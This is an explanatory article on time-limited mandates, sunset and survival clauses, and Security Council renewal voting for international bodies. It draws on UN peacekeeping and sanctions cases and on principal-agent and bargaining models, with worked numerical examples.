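# Mandate renewals, sunset clauses and periodic review of international bodies

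## What is a time-limited mandate?

A time-limited mandate is a decision that gives an international body its tasks and powers only until a set date. The body must stop on that date unless its members have voted to keep it. The United Nations (UN) runs most of its peacekeeping missions on such mandates, usually a year long. Governments have also put end dates on arms-control treaties, tariffs and the European Coal and Steel Community. Many other international bodies have no end date and continue until their members close them, though members have promised to review some of them every few years.

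These arrangements differ mostly in their default rule, meaning what happens if the members decide nothing, as they often do. In the UN General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states, about one in five annual agenda items produced no resolution or decision in 2024, according to the secretary-general's report *Mandate implementation review* (2025).

### Bodies and their mandates

The International Law Commission, a group of lawyers whom the General Assembly elects to develop and codify international law, framed a standard definition of an international organisation in 2011. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, words it in its glossary as an organisation "established by a treaty or other instrument governed by international law" and with its own legal personality. This means that the organisation itself, and not just the states behind it, can hold rights and duties. The UN, for example,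 can sign contracts, own buildings and bring lawsuits in its own name. Members are mostly states, though the definition allows others.

"International body" is a looser term. It also includes anything an organisation sets up within itself, such as a committee or a peacekeeping mission, and groups that governments run without a founding treaty, such as the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

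A mandate is the decision that tells such a body what to do and what it may do, and sometimes when to stop. For the United Nations it is a request or directive for action, which may stand in the UN Charter or in a resolution or decision of a body where member states vote. Diplomats use the word both for the whole document and for each instruction in it, which makes counts of mandates hard to compare. The UN secretariat's recent budget papers cite nearly 4,000 documents as the basis for its work. A single mission can have a very long list of instructions: in 2018 Secretary-General António Guterres complained that the one in South Sudan had 209 tasks, as Security Council Report's *Is Christmas Really Over?* (2019) recounts. (Security Council Report is a research organisation that follows the Council's work.)

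Only the member states can create, change or retire a UN mandate, and the staff carry it out. Political scientists call the members who delegate a task the principals and the body that performs it their agent, terms borrowed from the economics of employment. The terms are useful because an agent may have its own aims or know more about the work than the principals do.

### Why members find it hard to hold a body to account

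Grant and Keohane (2005) argue in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* that accountability requires some people to have a recognised right to set standards for others, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they have not. Voters do much of this in a democracy, but international bodies have no electorate. Their officials answer to governments, and only some of those governments answer to voters.

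People also disagree about who should judge an international body. Grant and Keohane distinguish the people who entrust a body with power from the people affected by its decisions. The World Bank, which lends to poorer countries, answers to the states that empowered it, but its critics complain that it does not answer to the poor people its policies affect. Both statements can be true, so the two sides often fail to address each other's point. Only states vote on renewals, so governments on the Security Council can vote to close a peacekeeping mission, but the families living beside its base have no vote.

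Courts offer little help. Under section 2 of the United Nations' (1946) convention on privileges and immunities, the UN is immune from "every form of legal process" unless it expressly waives that immunity in a particular case. People harmed by cholera in Haiti sued the UN and its mission there in an American court, which dismissed the case under this rule. On appeal, the United States' *Georges v. UN Amicus Brief* defended the dismissal on the ground that nobody can sue the UN or its mission without a waiver.

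Immunity is meant to keep international organisations independent. Without it, the courts of any one country could interfere with work that many countries had agreed on. Lawyers seem unlikely to give it up soon. In May 2026 the International Law Commission's drafting committee settled on a guideline under which states are to respect the immunity of international organisations. The committee's chair presented it in *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties* (Fife, 2026), alongside a second guideline under which the organisations should offer private parties other ways to settle disputes, such as arbitration. These may help a contractor or an employee with a claim, but they do not let anyone challenge whether the organisation should exist.

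The members can rewrite the body's mandate, cut its funding or close it, but they have to agree with one another first. Kouroutakis (2022), in *Sunset Clauses in International Law and their Consequences for EU Law*, a study for the European Parliament, notes that treaties among many states are harder to amend than treaties between two. The study's example is the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investments in energy and can be amended only by unanimity. Under that rule, one member that is content with the current terms can block any change. Lock-in results when nobody can any longer undo an early decision or remove an early holder of power.

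Grant and Keohane argue that multilateral organisations are in many respects more accountable than powerful states, because their officers answer to supervisors, who in turn answer to governments. Even so, members can watch a body closely, dislike what they see, and still fail to agree on what to do about it.

### Four designs

One type of time-limited mandate ends on a fixed date. The European Coal and Steel Community, which placed the coal and steel industries of six countries under a common authority, had a treaty with a fifty-year term. The treaty took effect on 23 July 1952 and, as Kouroutakis records, expired on 23 July 2002.

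More often, the members expect to meet again before the mandate ends and decide whether to continue it. The Security Council has traditionally extended the mandate of the UN force in Cyprus by six months at a time. A decision to continue is called a renewal, and it may change the body's tasks or keep them the same. If the members need more time to negotiate, or are waiting for the outcome of peace talks or a review, they can adopt a technical rollover, which is a short renewal with no other changes. If they do not renew the mandate in time, it lapses.

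A body with an open-ended mandate, by contrast, continues until its members vote to end it. The UN Truce Supervision Organization, which has had military observers in the Middle East since 1948, has an open-ended mandate and does not report regularly to the Security Council. Security Council Report counted three operations with open-ended mandates, including the mission in Kosovo, among the fourteen UN peacekeeping operations in the field at the end of 2018. The Council renewed the mandates of the other eleven at regular intervals.

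The last design adds a review clause to a body that has no end date. The members must examine the body at set times, but it continues if they reach no conclusion. The closest large example is the UN's "quadrennial comprehensive policy review", in which member states give guidance to all UN development agencies every four years. The review covers policy, and no agency's existence depends on it.

| Design | Example | If the members do nothing |
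|---|---|---|
| Ends on a fixed date | European Coal and Steel Community | The body ends |
| Ends unless renewed | UN force in Cyprus | The mandate lapses and the mission has to close |
| Continues unless ended | UN Truce Supervision Organization | The body continues |
| Continues but must be reviewed | UN development system | The review does not take place and the body continues |

A fixed end and a renewable mandate have the same default, so they differ in what everyone expects and plans for. A body can move from one to the other. The Security Council had renewed the mandate of UNIFIL, its force in Lebanon, many times before it voted unanimously in August 2025 to extend it "for a final time". UN Peacekeeping's *Security Council Extends UNIFIL's Mandate* (2025) reproduces the resolution. The force is to stop operating on 31 December 2026 and withdraw within a year.

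The members who set a final date can later change it. Lebanon asked for an extension after a new war broke out in March 2026. Diplomats said support for the idea was strong but not unanimous, according to *'Strong support’ at UN to extend UNIFIL for limited period* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Naharnet in late August. By 20 November the Council had reaffirmed its support for the force without moving the date, according to Naharnet's *UN reaffirms support for force in southern Lebanon* (2026).

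The United Nations found that more than 85% of its active mandates contain no instructions on review or termination, which leaves them open-ended. The General Assembly has since called for model review and retirement clauses that drafters could copy into new resolutions, according to IISD's *UNGA Strengthens Mandate Creation, Implementation and Review*.

### What can carry an end date

An end date can apply to a whole organisation, as in the coal and steel treaty, or to a single mission, as in Cyprus, where the UN itself has no end date. It can also apply to a single power or provision. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles between the Allies and Germany had no overall end date, but several of the economic obligations it placed on Germany ran for only five years. Kouroutakis calls such a clause "sectional", and also describes "indirect" clauses, where one document sets the end date of another. For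 example, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran put an eight-year limit on a set of European Union sanctions.

Peacekeeping budgets follow a different timetable from mandates, and a mission without money cannot use the legal authority its mandate gives it. Each May and June, a committee of the General Assembly settles the budgets, which take effect on 1 July. The committee examines them post by post, and Security Council Report thinks this process can border on a review of the mission's mandate. Even the mission in Kosovo, which has no end date, needs a new budget every year.

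Leaders' terms also expire. Guterres's second five-year term as secretary-general ends on 31 December 2026, the same day as the Lebanon mandate. The office will continue under a successor, so a fixed term lets members regularly decide who holds the office, but not whether it should exist.

Drafters can set a mandate to end on a calendar date, a fixed number of years after a treaty enters into force, or when a particular event occurs. For example, one customs convention on the transport of goods ends if it has fewer than five member states for twelve consecutive months. Tying the end to an event can lead to disputes over whether the event has happened, which a calendar date avoids.

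A number of years in a treaty can be a guaranteed minimum rather than an end date. For example, the Montreux Convention of 1936, which governs the passage of ships through the Turkish straits, was to "remain in force for twenty years" and is still in force today. Kouroutakis calls such a provision a duration clause, because nothing expires automatically when the period ends.

### Two meanings of "sunset clause"

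A sunset clause ends a body, a power or a treaty on a set date unless the members renew it. The phrase became popular in the United States in the 1970s, after the Watergate scandal. Common Cause, a nonpartisan campaign group, wanted laws to carry expiry dates because it thought this would make the political system more accountable.

Investment lawyers also use the term "sunset clause" for something that can have nearly the opposite effect. An investment treaty protects companies from one country that invest in another, often by letting them take the host government to arbitration. The treaty's sunset clause extends that protection after the treaty ends, for investments that companies made while it was in force. It is also called a "survival clause", as Wolters Kluwer's *The EU Termination Agreement and Sunset Clauses* explains, and that name is clearer.

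Kouroutakis cites an OECD survey that found survival clauses in 97% of 2,061 investment treaties. The fixed periods ran from five to 25 years. The agreement between the European Union and Singapore has the typical two stages. Either side can end the treaty with six months' notice, and investments made before it ends then stay protected for another twenty years.

The Energy Charter Treaty also has a twenty-year survival clause, which starts when a state withdraws. Climate campaigners say the treaty slows the move away from fossil fuels, but Jackson (2024), in *The Energy Charter Treaty*, points out that leaving it does not necessarily solve the problem. A government that leaves may still face claims from existing investors for two decades.

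Kouroutakis puts ordinary sunset clauses and survival clauses under one name, and there is some logic to this because the investor's protection under a survival clause eventually ends. But the two differ greatly in practice for a state that wants to leave an arrangement. An ordinary sunset clause releases the state if nobody acts, whereas a survival clause keeps it bound for years after it has acted to leave.

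### How the Security Council votes

The Security Council, which has fifteen members, issues most UN peacekeeping mandates. One member, called the penholder, drafts the resolutions on a given subject. For peacekeeping, the penholder is almost always France, the United Kingdom or the United States. A resolution passes if at least nine members vote for it and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. A permanent member's power to block a resolution this way is called the veto. It does not apply to procedural questions, which pass with any nine votes.

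In practice, a permanent member of the Security Council can abstain on a resolution it dislikes but does not want to block, although Article 27 of the UN Charter, quoted in the United Nations' *Voting System*, refers to "the concurring votes of the permanent members", which could be read as requiring all five to vote yes. The Procedure of the UN Security Council's *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement* discusses Resolution 2504, on aid deliveries into Syria, which passed in January 2020 with one permanent member in favour and the other four abstaining. The Council needs nine votes and no veto to renew a mission, and the same to pass a resolution closing one.

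## Why do states give a body an end date?

There are two main explanations. The control explanation is that members who distrust a body's staff and cannot watch them closely use an end date to control them, since the staff know they will need the members' approval again. The learning explanation is that members do not yet know how an arrangement will work out for each of them, mainly relative to one another, and want a chance to change its terms once they do.

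### Controlling the staff

Principal-agent theory is about how an employer, or a group of governments, can get good work from people it cannot watch constantly. The officials of an international body may, for example, want a larger budget or a longer mission than its members intended. An end date works like a fixed-term contract for the whole body. Members can ignore most of its daily work, but its officials know that the members will vote on whether to renew it.

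States have other ways to protect themselves besides end dates. In *The Continent of International Law*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that states delegate to international organisations when it helps them reach their goals, but rarely without a safeguard. Powerful states may insist on weighted votes, for example, and states that fear an uncertain outcome usually keep the option to renegotiate or leave.

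The threat of closure changes what officials do when they expect to lose more by disobeying the members than they would gain. Suppose, for illustration, that officials value following their own priorities at 10 and the body's survival at 100. If they follow their own priorities, the members refuse renewal 30% of the time. If they do as the members asked, the members still refuse 10% of the time, because of budget cuts or quarrels that have nothing to do with the body. Disobeying therefore raises the risk of closure by 20 percentage points, an expected loss of 20. This exceeds the gain of 10, so the officials obey.

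The threat of non-renewal only works if the members can judge the body's performance. If they can barely tell good work from bad, they might refuse renewal 15% of the time after disobedience and 10% after obedience. Disobedience would then raise the officials' risk of losing the mandate by only 5 percentage points, and they would follow their own priorities. A mandate with 209 tasks, like the one for South Sudan in 2018, makes performance harder to judge, because almost any mission would fail at some of them.

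The members must also be able to agree to end the body. An end date makes this easier because opponents can withhold their votes for renewal instead of having to win a majority for closing it, though the number of opponents needed depends on the voting rules. But members may want different things from the same body. If one government would punish officials for investigating its ally and another would punish them for failing to, the officials risk closure either way, so the threat gives them little guidance.

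The threat of closure gives members control over a body only if they can bear to lose it. Governments that rely on a mission to keep two armies apart are unlikely to close it over late reports. The mission's officials know this, so the threat is weakest against the bodies that members need most. It is also weak against a body that is certain to close, because good work cannot save it. A fixed final date therefore gives members less control than a date they might extend.

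The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which began work in 1995 as a final court for trade disputes, had no end date, but its judges served four-year terms. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) uses it as an example of a body that one member turned against. The founding agreement allowed countries to impose protective tariffs in special circumstances that it did not clearly define. The United States used such tariffs often and kept losing cases about them. It accused the court of overreach and disabled it in 2019 by blocking new appointments as the judges' terms ran out. The prospect of being disabled had evidently not led the court to rule as the United States wanted, and when the United States blocked the appointments, every other member lost the court too.

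### Learning who gains

The American complaint was partly about a disobedient agent and partly about a bargain that had turned out worse than the United States expected. A bargain can turn out worse than expected even if the staff do exactly as they should. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) presents a formal model of this problem.

In Koremenos's model, states want to cooperate but do not know how the gains will divide between them. They learn about the true division from experience while the agreement is in force. They can then use what they have learned to renegotiate, but this has a cost. Their results also vary for reasons unconnected with the agreement, and this variation, which Koremenos calls noise, makes the true division harder to see. The model predicts that states will more often limit an agreement's duration and plan to renegotiate when they are more uncertain about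 the division, and less often when there is more noise. Koremenos tested the idea in detail on one case, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

For example, two states could gain a combined 100 a year by cooperating, or 30 each by acting alone. They know that one of them will get 80 and the other 20, but not which. Each has an even chance of getting either share, so each expects 50 and signs the agreement.

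After five years it is clear which state is getting 20. If the deal is permanent, that state does better by leaving and earning 30. The winner then falls from 80 to 30 as well, and the two together earn 60 a year where they had earned 100. If the deal instead ends after five years, they can negotiate a new one. Suppose this costs them 10 in total, which they share, and they settle on equal shares of the gains. Over ten years, without discounting later income, the results are:

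| | State that got 20 | State that got 80 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent deal, which the loser leaves after five years | 250 | 550 | 800 |
| Five-year deal, renegotiated to equal shares | 345 | 645 | 990 |

Both states do better under the renegotiated deal, including the one that gives up its advantage. The shares don't have to be equal. Both states are better off than they would be after a breakup as long as each gets more than 31 a year, which is its outside income plus its yearly share of the negotiating cost.

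With an end date, the old terms expire, so the two states can renegotiate without either breaking its word. They could also renegotiate a permanent deal, but the winner would have a legal right to its 80 and might not believe the loser's threat to leave. The loser might then have to break the agreement to prove it was serious.

The end date is worth having only if the uncertainty is large. If the two possible shares were 60 and 40, the loser would still earn more than the 30 it could get outside the deal, so it would stay in a permanent one. Renegotiation would then move some money from one state to the other and waste 10.

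Now suppose that harvests and exchange rates affect the yearly results so much that the states can only guess who is losing. A state that is certain it has the small share expects 20 a year. If it thinks there is a three-in-four chance that it has the small share, it expects 35, because there is still a one-in-four chance that it has the 80. It leaves only when it is more than five-sixths (about 83%) sure, because its expected income is then below 30.

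In a very noisy setting, each year's results might point to the true loser only 55% of the time. Even if all five years pointed to the same state, the chance that it really had the small share would be about 73%. That state would expect roughly 36 a year, so it would stay in a permanent deal. Renegotiating after five years would therefore cost 10 without preventing a breakup, and it might even move income towards the state that was already ahead. The states should either choose a longer term, so that they have more evidence when they meet, or not plan to renegotiate at all.

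Bowen and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion about learning, because the parties in their model can only stay or leave. One of the two parties gains from the agreement and the other gets nothing, but neither knows at first which it is. In the simplest version, with the same 100 a year and outside income of 30, each party stays as long as it thinks it has at least a 30% chance of being the favoured one. The first reward, such as a favourable ruling in a dispute, shows which party is favoured, and the other quits at once. Every such agreement eventually ends, even though the parties together would earn more by keeping it.

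Bowen and colleagues find that slow or ambiguous rulings can be useful. If an agreement also benefits people outside the bargain, as low tariffs benefit consumers, it may be best for the parties to learn as slowly as they can without losing interest in the agreement. The states Koremenos describes can safely learn faster because they can change the terms. An end date helps them only if they can strike a new deal when it arrives.

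### Coffee quotas and other treaties

The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 illustrates the learning explanation. It set export quotas to raise and stabilise the price of coffee, and importing countries agreed to enforce them. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) describes the dispute over how to divide the quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to preserve their dominance, while many African producers were growing quickly and expected to deserve more later. A limited term made agreement possible because neither side had to accept the quotas forever. Members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share of the total fell from 39.2% in 1962 to 30.8% in 1983.

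The United States probably would not have joined a permanent cartel. It disliked fixing prices but feared that unstable coffee prices would ruin its Latin American neighbours during the Cold War. By the time the cartel ended, the Cold War was over and those economies had diversified. Koremenos considers the cartel's end a success, like a patient no longer visiting the hospital because a broken limb has healed, though coffee growers who had relied on the higher prices may have disagreed.

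One case cannot show that states generally behave this way, so Koremenos also assembled a dataset, called the Continent of International Law like her book. It contains 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, drawn at random from the UN's published collection of treaties. They date from 1925 to 2004, and more than two-thirds are from 1970 to 1999. Most of the agreements have a limited duration, including over 80% of those on economics and just over half of those on the environment.

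Koremenos (2009), a working paper also titled *The Continent of International Law*, describes how two separate groups of researchers coded the agreements. One group read the texts and answered more than 500 questions about their design, including whether they had an end date. The other, which included Koremenos, studied the background and decided what problems the states had been trying to solve. For example, it judged that Denmark and Sweden faced serious uncertainty when they agreed in 1974 to protect the Öresund, the strait between them, because nobody knew how much pollution the water could take. Among the first 145 agreements, states faced this kind of uncertainty in 80% of those on economics and 48% of those on the environment, and the figures for limited duration follow a similar pattern.

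Koremenos (2005) tested the link more formally in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, using a random sample covering the same four fields. In line with the theory, states used a limited duration more often when uncertainty was high and when they were more risk-averse, and less often when doing so was more burdensome.

This is good evidence that states do not choose end dates carelessly, but it has limits. Researchers trained in the school of theory that the test was meant to support had to infer how uncertain the states had been, often long after the event. Using separate groups of coders reduces this problem but does not remove it. Drafters may also copy clauses from earlier treaties in the same field, which would produce some of the same patterns without anyone weighing the choice again.

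The test also concerns when states choose an end date, not whether cooperation lasts longer as a result. It mainly covers treaties, and according to Koremenos, the average agreement in the sample does not create an intergovernmental body, so it has no staff for the members to control. The dataset supports the learning explanation much more than the control explanation, and this support applies more directly to agreements on coffee or taxes than to organisations with their own powers.

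### Can an end date make a promise more credible?

A permanent promise seems more serious than a temporary one. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko used a version of this idea to compare American treaties, which need the Senate's consent, with executive agreements, which presidents conclude by other routes. He found that treaties stay in force longer and took this as a sign that they are stronger commitments.

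Koremenos replied that an agreement that ends when it was meant to has not failed. Between 1957 and 1967 the United States and Taiwan had four successive temporary agreements on surplus American farm goods. The goods and amounts changed from one agreement to the next, but the cooperation continued. Measuring only how long each agreement lasted would understate how long the two cooperated.

Koremenos's main argument is that states are more likely to keep promises they expect to remain in their interest. Other governments can therefore believe a state's five-year promise, but may suspect that it would break a permanent one after the first large shock. A limited term can also let states promise more, while they may accept a permanent treaty because it is vague. Koremenos argues that the coffee agreements changed what governments did far more than the permanent convention against racial discrimination,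 which she thinks committed the United States to little new behaviour.

The argument is convincing for coffee quotas, where each side could tolerate a bad result for a few years. It is weaker where the benefits depend on confidence about the distant future, or where a few bad years could do permanent damage.

### The costs of a short horizon

An inspection agency might want to build a laboratory that would cost 100, last indefinitely and produce benefits worth 15 a year. If the agency were guaranteed to exist for ten years, it would get 150 from the laboratory and should build it. With a one-year mandate, the decision depends on how likely the members are to renew each time. If the chance is 90%, the agency would survive ten years on average, and the laboratory is still worthwhile. If the chance is 80%, it would survive only five years on average and should not build. The break-even point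 is 85%. If everyone takes renewal for granted, a short mandate does little harm to investment, but it also does little to control the staff.

An expert with a permanent job elsewhere will hesitate to join a body that may close next year, and its current staff will start looking for work before the vote on renewal. Those with the best prospects can leave first. A body may therefore do its worst work shortly before its members judge it, in part because the coming vote has led staff to leave or stay away.

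Members may also hold back. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, a working paper in economics, models states that are unsure what their domestic politics will later require. In the model, the possibility that a state will leave lowers the best initial level of cooperation, and full cooperation is never the best choice. The best level still carries some risk of a breakup, because deeper cooperation is worth that risk. The model concerns states that break an agreement, but an end date also gives states a regular opportunity to leave.

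Each renewal also gives members a chance to make new demands. In the earlier example, both states would accept any division that gave each between 31 and 69 a year. That leaves 38 a year to fight over, and each has a reason to delay or bluff in the hope of a larger share. If they renegotiated every year at a cost of 10, they would spend 50 over five years instead of 10 for a single negotiation. The stronger side may also demand things unrelated to the agreement. Koremenos notes that under the American food agreements, the United States could promise to continue the relationship, or threaten to end it, to get its way on other foreign policy matters in the receiving country.

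Cooperation can change which states are stronger. A state that has closed factories or dismantled weapons under an agreement may be worse off if the agreement ends than it was before signing. *How Uncertainty About Outside Options Impedes International Cooperation* uses a game-theoretic model to study states' fear of this outcome. States that agree on deep cooperation have to compensate those it leaves vulnerable. But when nobody can be sure which states are vulnerable, the others have a reason to claim that they are too, so that they don't have to provide compensation. This makes deep cooperation harder to reach. An end date could add to states' fear of being weakened, because it sets the day on which a weakened state will have to bargain again.

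### What ceasefires suggest

Ceasefires in civil wars are an extreme case of this danger, because a group that lays down its weapons may not survive a broken promise. Park (2023), in *Does flexibility promote the implementation of civil war cease-fire agreements?*, studied 50 ceasefires from 1989 to 2008 and measured the flexibility of each by counting how many of five features it had: a clause allowing the parties to amend particular terms, a clause allowing them to amend the whole agreement, a plan for talks on unfinished details, a plan for talks on new subjects, and the absence of a statement that the agreement was binding. Park used news reports to find out when armed violence between the parties resumed.

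The more flexible ceasefires broke down faster. Each additional feature went with a 46% higher rate of violation, counting from the day the ceasefire took effect. Counting from signature, the increase was 32%, with weaker statistical evidence. Clauses promising outside enforcement appeared to reduce violations by nearly 80%, but this effect was no longer statistically significant once Park accounted for flexibility.

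Park's explanation is that a plan to renegotiate gives each side a reason to improve its position first, and in a civil war it can do that by seizing territory. Theories that favour flexibility usually assume that the parties will deal with each other many times and so can recover from a single violation, but a rebel group that has disarmed may not be able to.

Flexibility may have been a symptom of a weak agreement. Groups that distrusted each other, or signed half-heartedly, may have left more questions open and would have gone back to fighting anyway. Park controlled for several such influences, including whether the parties signed during or after the war, but still warns against treating the result as proof of causation. Fifty agreements is also a small sample for this many variables.

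The findings apply only partly to international bodies. None of the five features is an end date, and a plan for further talks does not make the existing terms expire. Governments on the Security Council or in a trade organisation also expect to keep meeting, and losing one vote seldom threatens their existence. Park's reasoning does apply where members can gain bargaining power by breaking the rules shortly before a renewal, or where they have given up something they cannot quickly get back. An arms agreement that requires one side to destroy its weapons first would have both problems, while a coffee quota has much less of either.

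## Who gains power when a mandate must be renewed?

An end date gives members some power over a body's staff and gives some members power over others. If the mandate lapses unless members vote to renew it, a government that would not miss the body can demand concessions from governments that would. If it continues without a vote, governments that like the body as it is have the advantage. The size of this advantage depends on the voting rule, because a government can hold out for better terms only if the others need its vote.

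### Proposals and fallbacks

The standard model of this kind of bargaining comes from work on American school budgets. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) imagined an official, the agenda setter, who proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law sets in advance. The setter wants to spend as much as possible, so he or she proposes the largest budget that a majority still prefers to the fallback.

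A low fallback helps the setter. If rejecting the budget means closing the schools, parents will accept a budget well above the one they would have chosen. Oregon let each school district spend an amount based on its 1916 budget, plus 6% a year, without asking the voters. In many districts that amount was zero. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that districts with a low 1916 base would spend more than otherwise similar districts, because their voters faced a worse fallback.

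The same reasoning applies to an international body. Let its strength run from 0, where it no longer exists, to 10, where it has all the powers and money that anyone has proposed. Each government has an ideal strength and prefers outcomes closer to it. Suppose three governments with ideals of 1, 4 and 8 each hold a veto, and the one that wants 8 writes the draft.

If a lapse means an outcome of 0, the government whose ideal is 4 would end up four points from its ideal. It therefore accepts anything up to 8, which is no further away (Romer and Rosenthal also count a tie as a yes). The government whose ideal is 1 would be one point away after a lapse, so it accepts nothing above 2. Either government can veto, so the draft cannot go above 2.

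If the body instead continues at 8 when the governments fail to agree, the government whose ideal is 8 blocks every cut. The other two both want a weaker body, but they have nothing to threaten that government with.

| Veto holder's ideal | Accepts, if the body otherwise lapses (0) | Accepts, if the body otherwise continues at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 8 |
| 4 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 8 |
| 8 | 0 to 10 | Only 8 |

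Now suppose that two votes out of three are enough and nobody has a veto. If the mandate lapses without a renewal, the drafter needs only the vote of the government whose ideal is 4, and can get 8 instead of 2. The veto was therefore worth six points to the government that wanted a weak body.

Majority voting gives a lot of power to whoever writes the draft, though. If the fallback were 8 and the government whose ideal is 1 wrote the draft, it could propose 1. The middle government, whose ideal is 4, would agree because 1 is three points from its ideal and 8 is four. It would get 4 only if it could propose a rival draft. Any member of the Security Council may do that, but the penholder writes the first draft.

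Real governments can also do more than say yes or no. The one whose ideal is 1 might announce that it will veto anything higher, and the others would have to decide whether to believe it. A government can also ask for something unrelated to the body's strength. Ungar's analysis for the International Crisis Group, *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions*, gives an example from 2023, when the Council had to renew its sanctions on the Somali Islamist group Al-Shabaab. Russia privately threatened a veto unless the United Kingdom deleted a brief reference to Eritrea. The same reference had appeared every year since 2009 without a strong Russian objection, but Eritrea had since begun siding with Russia in General Assembly votes on the war in Ukraine.

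The model also suggests that end dates can strengthen the officials they are meant to control. In the 1970s, the United States Congress was considering "sunset legislation" under which government programmes would need new budget authority at least every five years. Romer and Rosenthal thought this could strengthen agencies that legislators were unwilling to close. If overworked committees let such an agency write its own proposal, it could ask for a large budget, knowing that the alternative was zero. Officials of a body that members need can therefore use the threat of closure against those members.

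This danger is smaller in the Security Council, because a member state writes the draft and at least one permanent member would often accept letting the mandate lapse.

### The mission in Kosovo

Under Resolution 1244, the UN mission in Kosovo continues unless the Security Council decides otherwise, a default that protects existing arrangements. The Council created the mission in June 1999, after NATO's war with Yugoslavia, to administer the territory. Kosovo declared independence in 2008. The United States, the United Kingdom and France recognised it, but Russia and China did not.

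A government that regards Kosovo as an independent state has little reason to want a UN administration there, but it cannot close the mission if Russia or China objects. The mission was still operating at the end of 2018, ten years after Kosovo declared independence.

If the UN mission in Kosovo had needed yearly renewal, any of the three Western permanent members could have ended it with a veto. They could also have agreed to renew it only under a new mandate that accepted Kosovo's independence. Russia would presumably have vetoed that mandate, and the mission might well have lapsed.

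Missions that do need renewal have come under this kind of pressure. In 2010, the last year of its mission in Nepal, the Council renewed the mission for only four months at a time. It shortened the terms of its missions in Western Sahara and in Abyei, a territory that Sudan and South Sudan both claim, to push the parties back into talks. In August 2025 it set a final date for its force in Lebanon. A permanent member that wanted that force closed could veto the next renewal, so it did not have to persuade the others to close it.

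A mission can continue long after its first end date. The UN Security Council has kept renewing the mandate of its force in Cyprus since 1964. Most mission renewals are unanimous, according to Security Council Report. But a unanimous vote may follow hard bargaining, so voting records are not enough to determine how often the fear of a lapse changed a mandate.

### The reverse veto

Like the Kosovo mission, the Security Council's sanctions on Iraq would continue unless the Council voted to end them, but the consequences were much worse. The Council cut off nearly all trade with Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Lifting the sanctions required a new resolution, which the United States or the United Kingdom could veto. Ungar recounts that the sanctions increased hunger, malnutrition and disease among Iraqis. The Council lifted most of the sanctions only in May 2003, after the United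 States and the United Kingdom had invaded Iraq and overthrown its government.

In 1993 the legal scholar David Caron described the problem as a "reverse veto", which lets one permanent member stop the Council from ending something it has already begun. That member is in the same position as the government on the 0 to 10 scale whose ideal is 8 when the default is to continue at 8.

*Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith 2015) discusses Caron's argument that a resolution would not expire just because the Council took no further action. Caron proposed that the resolution creating a measure should also set a different voting rule for ending it. A permanent member could still block the Council from imposing sanctions, but it could no longer keep them in place against the wishes of nearly everyone else.

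Galbraith points out that the reverse veto also makes members more reluctant to let a resolution pass in the first place, because they know it will be hard to undo. A government might accept a year of sanctions on a country it trades with but refuse sanctions that another government could make permanent by vetoing their repeal. This resembles Koremenos's argument that a limited term can let states promise more when the future is uncertain, but here members also worry about another member's veto.

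### Sanctions with an end date

The Council mostly set end dates, a simpler remedy than Caron's. In March 2001, for example, it put a one-year limit on certain sanctions against Liberia. Oette (2002), in *A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq*, described the change as the end of unlimited sanctions in the Council's recent practice.

The Liberian resolution also required the Council, when the year was over, to consider whether Liberia had complied with the Council's other demands before deciding on renewal. Galbraith thinks it unclear whether anyone could enforce such a standard. It is hard to see how they would, because a permanent member that wants the sanctions to end can veto an extension whether or not Liberia has complied.

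An end date on UN sanctions gives the veto to permanent members that want to end them, rather than to those that want to keep them. Mali benefited from this in August 2023, when Russia alone blocked the renewal of UN sanctions there. Russia said Mali's government had asked for the sanctions to end. According to Ungar, Western diplomats thought Russia was retaliating because the UN experts monitoring the sanctions had linked the Russian military company Wagner to sexual violence in the conflict. The African members of the Council had themselves rejected Mali's request. If the sanctions had been open-ended, Russia would have needed nine votes and no veto from another permanent member to lift them.

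Even without a veto, an end date can leave sanctions dependent on a single vote. In May 2024 the Council renewed its arms embargo on South Sudan and its sanctions on Libya with nine votes each, the minimum required. China, Russia, three African members and Guyana abstained, and one more abstention would have ended the measures.

North Korea is a better comparison than Kosovo because the Council had applied both defaults to the same country. The sanctions on North Korea had no end date, but the panel of experts that monitored them needed regular renewal. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, which closed the panel and left the sanctions in force. Ungar attributes the veto to Russia's use of North Korean weapons in Ukraine and its wish to avoid the panel's criticism and show support for North Korea.

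Russia had also proposed that the sanctions should need renewal, which the United States and its allies refused. Global Issues' *General Assembly debates Russia's veto of DPR Korea sanctions panel* (2024) reports that the American diplomat Robert Wood called this an ultimatum, in which the Council could either give way on the sanctions or lose the panel's investigations. Russia was in effect using its power to block the panel's renewal to bargain for the same power over the sanctions, which had no end date. The United States and its allies lost the panel but kept their reverse veto over the sanctions.

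By then, governments on the Council understood what these clauses did. Ungar writes that China, Russia and the African members favour more sunset clauses in sanctions resolutions. In 2023 the African members and the United Arab Emirates got one added to the sanctions on Sudan. The North Korean case gives governments that want sanctions to last a reason to resist such clauses, while the Iraqi case gives a reason to include them. An end date prevents one country from prolonging harmful sanctions, but it also lets one country end useful ones for its own reasons.

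### The Iran snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used the default rule in a more elaborate way. Since 2006, the Council had imposed sanctions on Iran with no general end date. Galbraith notes that the United States held a reverse veto over these sanctions during the negotiations. Iran wanted relief from the sanctions, but the United States was willing to give it only if Russia and China could not later prevent them from returning.

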